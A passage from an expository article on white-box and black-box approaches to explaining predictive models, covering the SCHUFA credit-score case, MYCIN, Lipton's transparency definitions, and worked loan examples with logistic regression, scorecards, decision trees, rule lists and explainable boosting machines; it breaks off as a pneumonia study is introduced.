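# White-box and black-box approaches to explaining AI models

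## What makes a model a white box or a black box

Researchers have two main strategies for explaining what a predictive model does. In the white-box strategy, they show the model's inner structure in words or diagrams, for instance by printing the questions that make up a short decision tree. In the black-box strategy, they vary the inputs and show how the outputs change, without examining the model's inner structure. Both strategies belong to the field called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. The field's vocabulary is unsettled. "Black box" can mean a model that outsiders are not allowed to inspect or one that nobody can understand even after inspecting it, and many writers use the phrase for both.

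### What a model is, and who wants reasons

A predictive model is a mathematical function. It takes features, which are input variables such as a person's income or age, and returns a prediction, such as the chance that the person will repay a loan. The linear model is one of the simplest forms:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Each X is a feature, each w is a weight, and β is a starting value. The developer chooses this form. A learning algorithm then sets the model's parameters, β and the weights, so that the outputs come close to the known outcomes of past cases (the training data). A lender with 10,000 finished loans might train on 8,000 and keep the other 2,000 as test data, because a model can match its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

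After training, the function a model computes stays fixed, and most explanations concern this function. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding a model from the more ambitious aim of using it to understand the world. For example, a loan officer can know exactly how a formula treats late payments without knowing whether late payments cause defaults.

Test results show the lender how often the model errs, but not why it made any particular decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for reasons to a gap between what training optimizes and what people care about in use. An employer wants hiring to be lawful and ethical as well as productive, but only part of that can be expressed as a number for an algorithm to maximize.

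A person who is scored wants to know what counted against them. In October 2023 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sent a man a table of every score it had passed to its customers over the previous twelve months. The scores sent to one bank put his estimated probability of meeting his obligations at between 2.13 and 22.43 percent, and the letter didn't explain why they differed. He sued, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set out what a person in his position may demand. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling, the agency must explain which criteria it uses and how it weighs the kinds of data against each other, and must address obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores. This duty applies only where a third party relied largely on the score in deciding about a contract. The appeal court in Dresden had considered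 that condition irrelevant, so the Federal Court sent the case back.

Developers want to find faults and judge whether a model will still work when conditions change from those in the training data. An auditor checks the model against a standard, such as a ban on racial discrimination. Lipton observes that accuracy and similar test metrics offer little assurance that a model meets such a standard. The auditor also needs to know about the whole pattern of decisions, while a loan applicant asks about only one.

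### From printed rules to unreadable networks

Explanation was an early goal of AI research. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, used if-then rules. Medical experts supplied the knowledge and the team encoded it, without using a learning algorithm. Rule 543, for example, covers bacterial meningitis when only circumstantial evidence is available. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule adds three organisms to the possible causes, including *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.4 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.2.

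MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group soon saw that an English version would also be useful to physicians. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY, which a user could type repeatedly to move up the chain of reasoning, and added HOW for moving down its other branches.

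Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session in which the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Typing WHY brings up a rule that connects this to immunosuppression. A second WHY brings up a rule connecting immunosuppression to steroids, and a third leads to Rule 543 and the organisms causing the meningitis. When the project later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program.

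However, MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them. One rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but nothing in MYCIN recorded this. Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) recalls an essay he wrote in April 1975, a few months after joining the project, on why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. MYCIN also had no recorded reason for much of the order of its questions. Clancey explains that it tried competing rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had happened to enter them.

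Statisticians had their own readable models. They had long fitted formulas like the linear one above to data and read off the weights. In the 1980s they added classification and regression trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and additive models, which replace each straight-line term with a curve. Lenders liked regression partly because they could read it. Lipton cites a technical report in which the American credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a relative of the linear model that yields a probability.

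A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, so the effect of any one weight depends on many others. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. MYCIN could display the rules that had produced its advice, but someone has to construct a network's explanation separately, and that explanation may not match what the network computes.

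### Access and understanding

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Guidotti and colleagues make the same distinction, defining a black box as a model whose internals the observer either does not know or knows but cannot interpret. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects this definition along with many others.

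Access and understanding can occur separately. An examiner has access if they are allowed to see the model's parameters and structure. The model is understandable if a person who sees all of them can follow how they produce a prediction. Combining the two conditions gives four cases. The scorecard in the table below is a model that assigns points for each criterion and adds them up.

| | A person could follow the inside | A person could not follow the inside |
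|---|---|---|
| **Examiner has access** | Published scorecard, such as SCHUFA's new score | Neural network with public weights |
| **Examiner has no access** | Secret scorecard, such as SCHUFA's older industry scores | Neural network behind an interface |

SCHUFA has occupied both cells on the left. Its new score runs from 100 to 999 and uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points, which SCHUFA promises people can easily add up themselves. For the older scores, the agency disclosed the kinds of data it used but treated the weights and the groups to which it compared each person as trade secrets. Blasek (2025) counts six industry scores with more than 250 criteria in total, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the earlier number at about 100. Even an insider who could see the weights might have struggled to follow 100 criteria, so the older scores don't fit the lower cell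 perfectly. The agency is also still partly in that cell. Hesse reports that an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the published score, including one for mortgages.

The distinction matters because publishing a secret scorecard makes it readable, while publishing a network's weights gives outsiders a very long list of numbers. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. The German ruling reflects this difference. According to Pfitzer, the agency must enable people to understand which of their data it used and how, but it doesn't have to give them a complex formula or describe every computing step. Trade secrecy is not an absolute defence either, because a court or supervisory authority has to weigh it against the person's interest. People therefore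 have a right to understanding that does not depend on a general right of access.

The black-box strategy also requires access, because it depends on submitting inputs and seeing outputs. A customer who uses a language model through an interface has plenty of this access, but a person with one of the older SCHUFA scores had almost none. The agency scored the file it held, and nobody could resubmit that file with one fewer missed payment to see how the score changed.

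To outsiders, a simple proprietary model can look the same as a complex one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) mentions that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the official air quality index with another company's proprietary model. Residents could not infer from the model being proprietary whether it was a short formula or something no expert could have followed.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

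Most later work on whether people can understand a model starts from definitions that Lipton proposed. He distinguishes between the transparency of the entire model, of its parts, and of the procedure that trained it.

*Simulatability* is a property of the entire model. A model has it if a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes an earlier experiment that tried to measure simulatability by comparing people's estimates of a linear model's output with the actual output. The paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. The field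 has no standard protocol, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a tree might correspond to "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model to the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. The inputs themselves must be meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Even then, Lipton warns against taking weights at face value. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

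*Algorithmic transparency* applies to training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee that the usual methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem.

Later authors kept these names but changed some of the definitions. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies algorithmic transparency to prediction rather than training, so the user has to understand the procedure that generates an output. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past case and copies its class. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), the term means that the mathematical path from input to output can be fully examined. Read literally, this definition would include every network with public weights, although Lipton uses deep networks as his example of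 models that lack algorithmic transparency.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange the three senses into levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from the original definitions. A network with half a dozen weights is simulatable, since a person could work through it with pencil and paper, but it may not be algorithmically transparent, since its training might reach different solutions from different starting points. A reader who sees a model called "algorithmically transparent" therefore needs to check which definition the writer is using.

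### Interpretable, explainable, and other neighbouring terms

The white-box/black-box distinction differs from the interpretable/explainable distinction and from a third one about timing. Many writers treat all three as interchangeable, and the reference entry *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* lists them as synonyms.

Writers disagree most about the terms "interpretable" and "explainable". For Rudin, an interpretable model has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain, while an explanation is a separate model that imitates a black box. The table of definitions in Zschech and colleagues shows little agreement. Miller equates the two words. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Broniatowski reserves "explanation" for a description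 of the mechanism behind an output and "interpretation" for relating the output to the user's goals. A printed decision tree would thus be an interpretable model for Rudin and an explanation for Broniatowski. Lipton advises anyone making a claim about interpretability to define the term first, and without a definition the claim seems hard to test.

An *ante-hoc* approach makes a model readable by choosing a suitable type of model before training. A *post-hoc* approach uses a separate procedure to explain the model after training. Post-hoc methods can also be white-box. For example, a program that extracts the decision rules from a trained tree runs after training and reads the model's internals. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, add that a post-hoc method can be entirely truthful. They cite the plot that shows how a model's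 output for one case changes as a single feature varies. Such a plot is partial, but it shows the model's own output.

Both white-box and black-box explanations can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. One applicant's path through a decision tree is a local white-box explanation, and a drawing of the full tree is a global one. A curve of one applicant's score against income is a local black-box explanation, and the average of such curves over all applicants is a global one. Global understanding can come all at once, which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) matches with simulatability, or module by module, which it matches with decomposability.

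### Three hard cases

A decision tree with 10,000 leaves, the end points that hold its predictions, contains 9,999 yes-or-no splits. If the tree is balanced, a single case passes through 13 or 14 of them, which a person can check in a minute or two. The full set of rules, at fifty to a page, would fill 200 pages, so the tree is transparent locally but opaque globally. Lipton anticipated this problem and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of the computation. Räz adds that a tree without a limit on its growth can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so being a tree doesn't guarantee that a model is readable. Sokol and Vogt point out that software can make such a tree somewhat easier to understand by extracting short rules from it or by comparing two neighbouring leaves to find a small change that would alter the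 outcome.

Computing one prediction of a linear model with 5,000 features by hand would take nearly fourteen hours, at five seconds for each of the 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. For this reason, Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. But a person can immediately see how each feature affects the output. Raising feature 37 by one unit changes the output by w₃₇, whatever the other 4,999 values are. Räz considers this a defining strength of linear models, because anyone who knows how one behaves at a single point knows how it behaves everywhere. A decision tree lacks this property, since its behaviour in one region doesn't show how it behaves in another.

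The answer about feature 37 is useful only to the extent that feature 37 has a clear meaning. If the training data contain fewer cases than features, a unique solution is no longer guaranteed unless the developer adds a constraint. The lasso, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero, may make such a model small enough for people to read.

Shapley values assign each feature a numerical share of a prediction. General-purpose programs estimate them using only the model's inputs and outputs. A version for tree models calculates them much faster by reading the splits and leaf values directly. This version requires access to the model's internals, but it runs after training and produces a list of numbers that doesn't show the splits or leaves.

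Sokol and Vogt's terms fit this hybrid, although their own example compares neighbouring leaves. They call information endogenous if it comes directly from the model and exogenous if it comes from a separate imitation. They say a method has high *translucency* if it uses the model's structure and low translucency if it probes the model with inputs. The tree version of Shapley values is endogenous and highly translucent. But if methods are classified by what they show the reader, it is a black-box method, because it shows how much each feature contributed and nothing about how the tree is built.

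### Opacity by degrees

Sokol and Vogt conclude from such cases that models lie on a "spectrum of opaqueness", and that different observers will place the same model at different points on it. An engineer who knows the hospital's data may easily understand a tree that means nothing to a patient. Even a fully visible model can mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and had to name its most important feature. Most tended to choose the feature at the top, which is not necessarily correct. On this account, a person or an algorithm still has to reason from what a transparent model shows, using whatever background knowledge is available in that setting.

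The new SCHUFA score is designed to be checked by hand, but adding up its twelve numbers correctly does not tell people why it rates them lower than the old score did. A report by the German consumer federation, vzbv (2026), quotes a person in Bavaria whose rating had dropped to "good" with no change in their finances that they could see, and who called the drop neither transparent nor justified. This is limited evidence, since people who complain to a consumer office are not a random sample, and this complaint is at least as much about the result as about the arithmetic.

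Räz's account allows transparency to depend on the observer without becoming a matter of taste. He also prefers a graded notion, in which interpretability declines as a tree grows and no one has to specify the number of leaves at which it ends. But he insists that grasping a model must be something people can teach, acquire and verify in one another, not just a feeling of having understood. An examiner can give someone the model and a new case and ask what the output will be, or how it would change if one input changed. Some audiences will do better than others, and the examiner can report by how much.

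The two-way split still partly holds. It only roughly classifies models by how well people understand them, because understanding varies along a continuum. Access is closer to yes-or-no, although disclosure can be partial. SCHUFA's 2023 letter, for example, rated each kind of data on a scale from "++" to "–" but left out the weights. The two strategies are still distinct procedures. Reading a model requires its parameters and a person able to follow them, whereas probing it requires only permission to submit inputs and record outputs. An examiner can do both to the same model, for example by drawing the top three levels of the 10,000-leaf tree and then plotting how the prediction responds to income.

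## How transparent models are read in words and pictures

A person reads a transparent model either by adding up terms or by finding the group a case belongs to. Logistic regression and additive models are sums, so the reader looks at what each feature adds. Decision trees and rule lists divide all possible cases into groups and give every case in a group the same prediction. Räz treats these as two separate paradigms of interpretability, because people understand a linear model through the form of its function and a tree through how it partitions the inputs.

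A hypothetical loan applicant illustrates the difference. The applicant earns 30,000 a year, spends half of it on debt repayments (a debt ratio of 0.5) and has missed two payments.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a linear score z and then converts it into a probability p, here the probability of repayment:

z = 1 + 0.05 · income − 3 · debt ratio − 0.8 · missed payments

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

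With income in thousands, the applicant's score is 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.6, which gives a repayment probability of 0.35. A score of zero gives 0.50, and the probability stays between 0 and 1 whatever the score.

The starting value and the three weights come from minimizing the logistic loss over past loans. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this loss as the sum of log(1 + exp(−y · f(x))), where f(x) is the score and y is 1 if the applicant repaid and −1 if they defaulted. This applicant would add 1.04 to the sum if they repaid but only 0.44 if they defaulted, because the model already rated default as more likely. A defaulter with a score of +3 would add 3.05. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights until no further change lowers the total.

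To put the weights into words, the reader needs the odds, p / (1 − p). Since z is the logarithm of the odds, adding to z multiplies the odds. One more missed payment lowers z by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45, called the odds ratio.

| Term | Contribution to z | In words, with the other features held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | +1.0 | |
| Income of 30,000 | +1.5 | Each extra 10,000 multiplies the odds of repayment by 1.65 |
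| Debt ratio of 0.5 | −1.5 | Each extra 0.1 multiplies the odds by 0.74 |
| Two missed payments | −1.6 | Each missed payment multiplies the odds by 0.45 |
| Total | −0.6 | Odds of 0.55, or a probability of 0.35 |

A lender could explain the prediction in one sentence: "Your income and your debts cancel each other out, and your two missed payments lower your estimated chance of repaying from 73 to 35 percent."

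People often misread an odds ratio as a statement about probability. Each missed payment shrinks this applicant's odds by the same factor, but the change in probability varies. The first lowers it from 0.73 to 0.55, the second to 0.35 and the third to 0.20, while a fifth would only lower it from 0.10 to 0.05. Ranking features by the size of their weights is also a mistake, because each weight is the effect of a whole unit. Debt ratio has the largest weight, −3, but one unit of debt ratio is the difference between someone with no debt repayments and someone who spends their entire income on them.

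### From weights to points

A scorecard replaces the weights with small whole numbers. If one point stands for 0.1 of z, the loan model becomes:

| Criterion | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 10 | 10 |
| Each full 10,000 of income | +5 | +15 |
| Each 0.1 of debt ratio | −3 | −15 |
| Each missed payment | −8 | −16 |
| Total | | −6 |

A second table converts totals into probabilities: −20 points means 12 percent, −10 means 27, 0 means 50, +10 means 73 and +20 means 88. Rudin and colleagues reserve the term "risk score" for scorecards with such a conversion table. Other scorecards have only a threshold, including one they reproduce that screens patients for sleep apnea. It assigns 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. A doctor can add up the points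 without a computer, and a total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman with an index of 32 has 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 points and screens negative. If she develops hypertension, her total rises to 4 and she screens positive.

Rounding the weights can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the lender wants even smaller numbers and lets one point stand for 0.5 of z. The starting value becomes 2 and the income term 1, without rounding. But each 0.1 of debt ratio should subtract 0.6 points, which rounds to 1, and each missed payment should subtract 1.6, which rounds to 2. The applicant's total is 2 + 3 − 5 − 4 = −4, or a probability of 12 percent instead of 35. Most of the error comes from the debt ratio, because its rounding error is counted five times.

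Rudin and colleagues describe another way in which rounding fails. If a model has two weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many weights of around 0.3 or less, rounding turns all the small ones into zero, even though together they may matter a great deal. They prefer to search directly for the whole-number weights, for instance between −10 and 10, that best balance a low loss against few criteria. A program called RiskSLIM does this for the logistic loss, and it produced 2HELPS2B, a seizure score used in intensive care units. In 2021 the search could take up to an hour for thousands of cases and tens of features, which is inconvenient for a physician who wants to change a requirement and try again.

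### Decision trees

A missed payment has the same effect on the sum above whether the applicant is rich or poor. In a decision tree, its effect can depend on the applicant's wealth, because later questions depend on earlier answers.

The classic method for building one, CART (short for classification and regression trees), starts with all the training cases and tries every feature and threshold. It keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two random picks from a group have different outcomes (the same case may come up twice). If a share p of the group defaulted, then:

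Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Suppose 50 of 100 past applicants defaulted. The impurity is 0.50, the maximum for two outcomes. Splitting the applicants by whether they missed two or more payments gives one group of 40 with 32 defaults and another of 60 with 18.

- Two or more missed payments: 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32
- Fewer than two: 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42
- Average, weighted by group size: 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.38

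Splitting on a debt ratio above 0.4 instead would give groups of 40 and 60 with 28 and 22 defaults, and an average of 0.45. CART therefore chooses missed payments. It then repeats the procedure within each group until it reaches a stopping rule, such as a minimum number of cases per leaf, and afterwards prunes splits that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree. The result might look like this:

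```
Two or more missed payments?        (100 applicants, 50 defaults)
├── yes: Income under 35,000?       (40 applicants, 32 defaults)
│        ├── yes: DEFAULT           (30 applicants, 28 defaults)
│        └── no:  REPAY             (10 applicants, 4 defaults)
└── no:  Debt ratio above 0.4?      (60 applicants, 18 defaults)
         ├── yes: DEFAULT           (20 applicants, 12 defaults)
         └── no:  REPAY             (40 applicants, 6 defaults)
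```

The applicant with two missed payments and an income of 30,000 takes the upper branch twice. This path can be written as a sentence: "If an applicant has missed two or more payments and earns less than 35,000, predict default; 28 of the 30 past applicants in this group defaulted." The applicant's debt ratio, which took 15 points off their scorecard total, does not affect this prediction, but it would have if they had missed fewer payments.

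### Greedy and optimal trees

CART is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never revises it. It can therefore miss a much better tree. For example, suppose 100 applicants have two yes-or-no features, with 25 applicants for each combination of answers, and people default when exactly one of their answers is yes. Splitting on either feature leaves two groups in which half the people defaulted, so impurity stays at 0.50 and a greedy method has no basis for choosing either split. Yet a tree that uses both features would classify everyone correctly.

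The alternative is to search for the best tree as a whole. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced a program for this named GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"). It minimizes

loss + λ × number of leaves

where the loss can be the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and λ is a penalty that the user sets. The loan tree above makes 2 + 4 + 8 + 6 = 20 errors in 100 cases and has four leaves. With λ = 0.01 it scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, which beats the two-leaf tree that stops after the first split (26 errors, 0.28). With λ = 0.05 the order reverses, 0.40 against 0.36. The penalty thus states how many errors a user would accept for a shorter tree. At 0.05, an extra leaf has to prevent more than five errors per hundred cases.

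Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every dataset. With 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of five, an exhaustive search must solve on the order of 100 million subproblems, and with 100 features about 320 billion. GOSDT avoids most of them by computing a lower bound on the score that any completion of a partly built tree could reach. If the finished leaves of a partial tree already contain 25 errors per hundred cases, no completion can score below 0.25. Once the program has found a tree that scores 0.24, it can discard the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It also finds the best subtree for each group of cases only once. The 30 applicants with several missed payments and low incomes are the same people whichever of the two questions comes first, so their best subtree is the same.

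When the bounds meet, the program has proved that no other tree scores better on the training data. If the user stops it early, it reports how far from optimal its current tree might be. CART doesn't report this, so someone with a poor CART tree can't tell whether trees of that size don't suit the problem well or the algorithm missed a good one.

The proof applies only to the thresholds included in the search. GOSDT works with yes-or-no features, so it turns income into a list of questions, one for each midpoint between neighbouring values in the data. Some other programs skip the midpoints between neighbours with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent.

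On Monk 2, a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues show a greedy CART tree with 16 leaves that classifies 69 percent of test cases correctly and an optimal GOSDT tree with 9 leaves that classifies 73 percent correctly. This example favours optimal trees, and the usual difference in accuracy is smaller. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which the average gap was one to two percentage points, although it reached ten on some datasets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also reports gains of a few points on new cases. For someone who has to read the Monk 2 tree, having seven fewer leaves may matter more than the four-point gain in accuracy.

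The search has also become much faster. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do most of their harm near the top of the tree and very little near the leaves. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches the first levels thoroughly while assuming greedy splits below them, then improves the lower parts separately. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and its trees were nearly as good.

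### Rule lists

Babbar and colleagues also cite a study in which users found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret and preferred deeper trees when the number of leaves was the same. A deep tree with few leaves has to be lopsided. In the extreme case, one answer to each question leads to a prediction and the other leads to the next question, which makes the tree a rule list.

Any tree can be rewritten as a list by turning each path into a rule. The loan tree becomes:

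1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments and earns under 35,000, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if they have missed two or more payments, predict repayment.
3. Otherwise, if their debt ratio is above 0.4, predict default.
4. Otherwise, predict repayment.

The first rule in the list that a case satisfies determines the prediction. The original applicant satisfies rule 1. Someone with three missed payments, an income of 50,000 and a debt ratio of 0.6 fails rule 1 but satisfies rule 2, so the model predicts repayment. They also meet the condition in rule 3, but it has no effect because rule 2 comes first.

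Each rule therefore depends on all the rules above it. Taken alone, rule 2 seems to reward people for missing payments. It makes sense only because the people it applies to didn't match rule 1 and so must earn at least 35,000. A full explanation of a prediction from far down a list has to include every earlier condition that the case didn't meet, which becomes tedious after ten or fifteen rules. A decision set avoids this problem by dropping the order. It predicts default if at least one of its rules applies, but each rule has to be complete in itself, such as "two or more missed payments and income under 35,000" or "fewer than two missed payments and a debt ratio above 0.4".

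Developers can also make the order of the rules informative. In a falling rule list, the probability of the outcome decreases from each rule to the next. A hospital could put the rules for patients in greatest danger at the top, so that staff identify these patients after one or two questions.

As with trees, older methods build lists greedily, one rule at a time. CORELS, a predecessor of GOSDT, uses the same kind of bounds to search for the optimal list. Lin and colleagues write that CORELS solves within a minute problems that might have taken earlier approaches weeks, months or years. Optimizing a list is exponentially easier than optimizing a full tree because a list can grow only at one end.

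### Additive models

Additive models return to sums. Their general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The link function g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up. For probabilities this is usually the logarithm of the odds, the same scale as z above. β₀ is the starting value, each fᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs, the formula is logistic regression. If the curves are staircases with a few whole-number steps, it is a scorecard.

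Statisticians traditionally fit the curves by backfitting. They fit a smooth curve for the first feature while holding the others constant, then one for the second, and keep going round until the curves stop changing. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) also goes round the features, but it builds each curve from very small decision trees. It is part of InterpretML, an open-source package from Microsoft. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe the training procedure:

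1. Sort the values of each feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases, and start every curve at zero.
2. Train a shallow tree that can use only the first feature.
3. Multiply the tree's predictions by a small number, the learning rate, and add the result to the first feature's curve.
4. Compute the residuals, the errors that remain, and train a tree on them using only the second feature.
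5. Continue through all the features, return to the first, and repeat for many cycles.

One step can be illustrated with the hundred applicants. To keep the arithmetic short, the model here predicts the chance of default directly, without a link function, and starts everyone at the average of 0.50. A two-leaf tree splits the applicants by missed payments. The group of 40 has a default rate of 0.80, which is 0.30 above the current prediction, and the group of 60 has a rate 0.20 below it. With a learning rate of 0.04, the curve rises by 0.012 for the first group and falls by 0.008 for the second. If no other feature explained any of the difference, 100 such steps would close 98 percent of the gap between the predictions and the groups' default rates.

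In practice, the other features take their turns in between, which is why the steps are so small. Applicants with high debt ratios tend to miss payments. If the first tree could correct the entire error at once, the model would credit missed payments with everything the two features have in common, simply because that feature came first. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) say in *InterpretML* that the learning rate is low enough that the order of the features doesn't matter.

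The curves remain readable after thousands of trees because each tree uses a single feature. Each tree on missed payments produces a step-shaped curve, and adding these curves together gives another step-shaped curve. The program can store the total as a lookup table with one number per bin and discard the trees. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees mix several features within a tree, so they can't be reduced to one table per feature.

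The program fits pairs of features last, after the curves for single features. In lecture slides on the method, Caruana (2020) describes freezing those curves, computing what they leave unexplained, and using an algorithm called FAST to rank the possible pairs by how well they match the remainder. Thirty features form 435 pairs, so the user chooses how many of the top-ranked pairs to add. The program then fits their surfaces by the same cycling procedure.

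The current software differs somewhat from this description. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation page, since February 2024 the default has combined the regular cycle with greedy steps and begun with a smoothing phase. The page warns that these changes can alter the curves, so two versions of the program may draw different pictures from the same data. By default, the software also trains 16 models on different samples of the cases and averages them. The spread among the 16 gives the error bars for each curve.

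### Reading a curve and a heat map

A curve has the feature's values along the horizontal axis and its contribution to the score on the vertical axis. The feature raises the prediction where the curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below zero. In a loan model, the curve for missed payments might be at +0.9 for none, +0.3 for one, −0.6 for two, −1.2 for three and −1.3 for four. The plot would show that the second missed payment lowers the score the most and that the fourth barely changes it. Logistic regression can't represent this pattern, because it subtracts the same 0.8 for each missed payment.

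A heat map displays a pair of features, with one on each axis and colour showing only what each combination contributes beyond the two features' separate curves. A dark patch at low income and high debt ratio would mean that the two together are worse than their separate curves suggest. To find the full effect of income on one applicant, the reader has to add the value from the income curve to the values from every heat map that includes income. The software's function for forcing a curve to rise or fall steadily changes only that curve, so InterpretML advises users to leave out pairs containing that feature if they need the whole model to behave that way.

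A single prediction is usually displayed as a bar chart of its terms in order of size. For the loan applicant, an invented EBM might give:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Missed payments (2) | −0.6 |
| Debt ratio (0.5) | −0.5 |
| Income (30,000) | −0.2 |
| Income and debt ratio together | −0.1 |
| Starting value | +0.4 |
| Total | −1.0 |

The total corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.27. In words: "Your missed payments counted most against you, followed closely by your debts."

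### What is exact

Each of these displays shows the model's actual calculation rather than an approximation of it. The contributions in the last table are the numbers that the EBM looks up and adds to make its prediction. The documentation shows in code that adding a case's term scores to the starting value, then applying the inverse of the link function, gives the output of the prediction function. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) call such explanations "lossless" in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. Similarly, the terms of the logistic regression add up to exactly −0.6, and the path through the tree contains every condition that led to its prediction. A person can therefore check an explanation by hand, although a correct sum doesn't show whether the weights are sensible.

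For logistic regression and EBMs with a log-odds link, the terms add up exactly to the score, but not to the probability. Two missed payments always subtract 1.6 from z in the logistic model. This lowers the original applicant's probability by 38 percentage points, but lowers it by only about 7 for someone whose other terms add up to 4. Dividing the probability itself among the features requires an additional rule.

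The display is the model, so editing one edits the other. If a lender sets the heat map for income and debt ratio to zero, this applicant's score rises by exactly 0.1, and anyone can use the old map to predict every other applicant's new score. Likewise, the scorecard with the coarser points is a different model from the one that gave 35 percent, and its table describes exactly how it reaches 12 percent.

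## What reading a model reveals and what it leaves out

A person who reads a transparent model can judge each of its rules before anyone relies on them, including rules that testing would miss. Suppose a lender's model contains an absurd rule that applies to one applicant in 10,000. A random test set of 2,000 loans has an 82 percent chance of containing no such applicant, in which case the rule doesn't affect the test score. Someone reading the model will find the rule listed with the others.

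Reading a model can also catch bad rules that score well on tests. Test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and share its peculiarities, so a rule that exploits one of those peculiarities works well on both. The standard example comes from a study of pneumonia patients.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives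 1.

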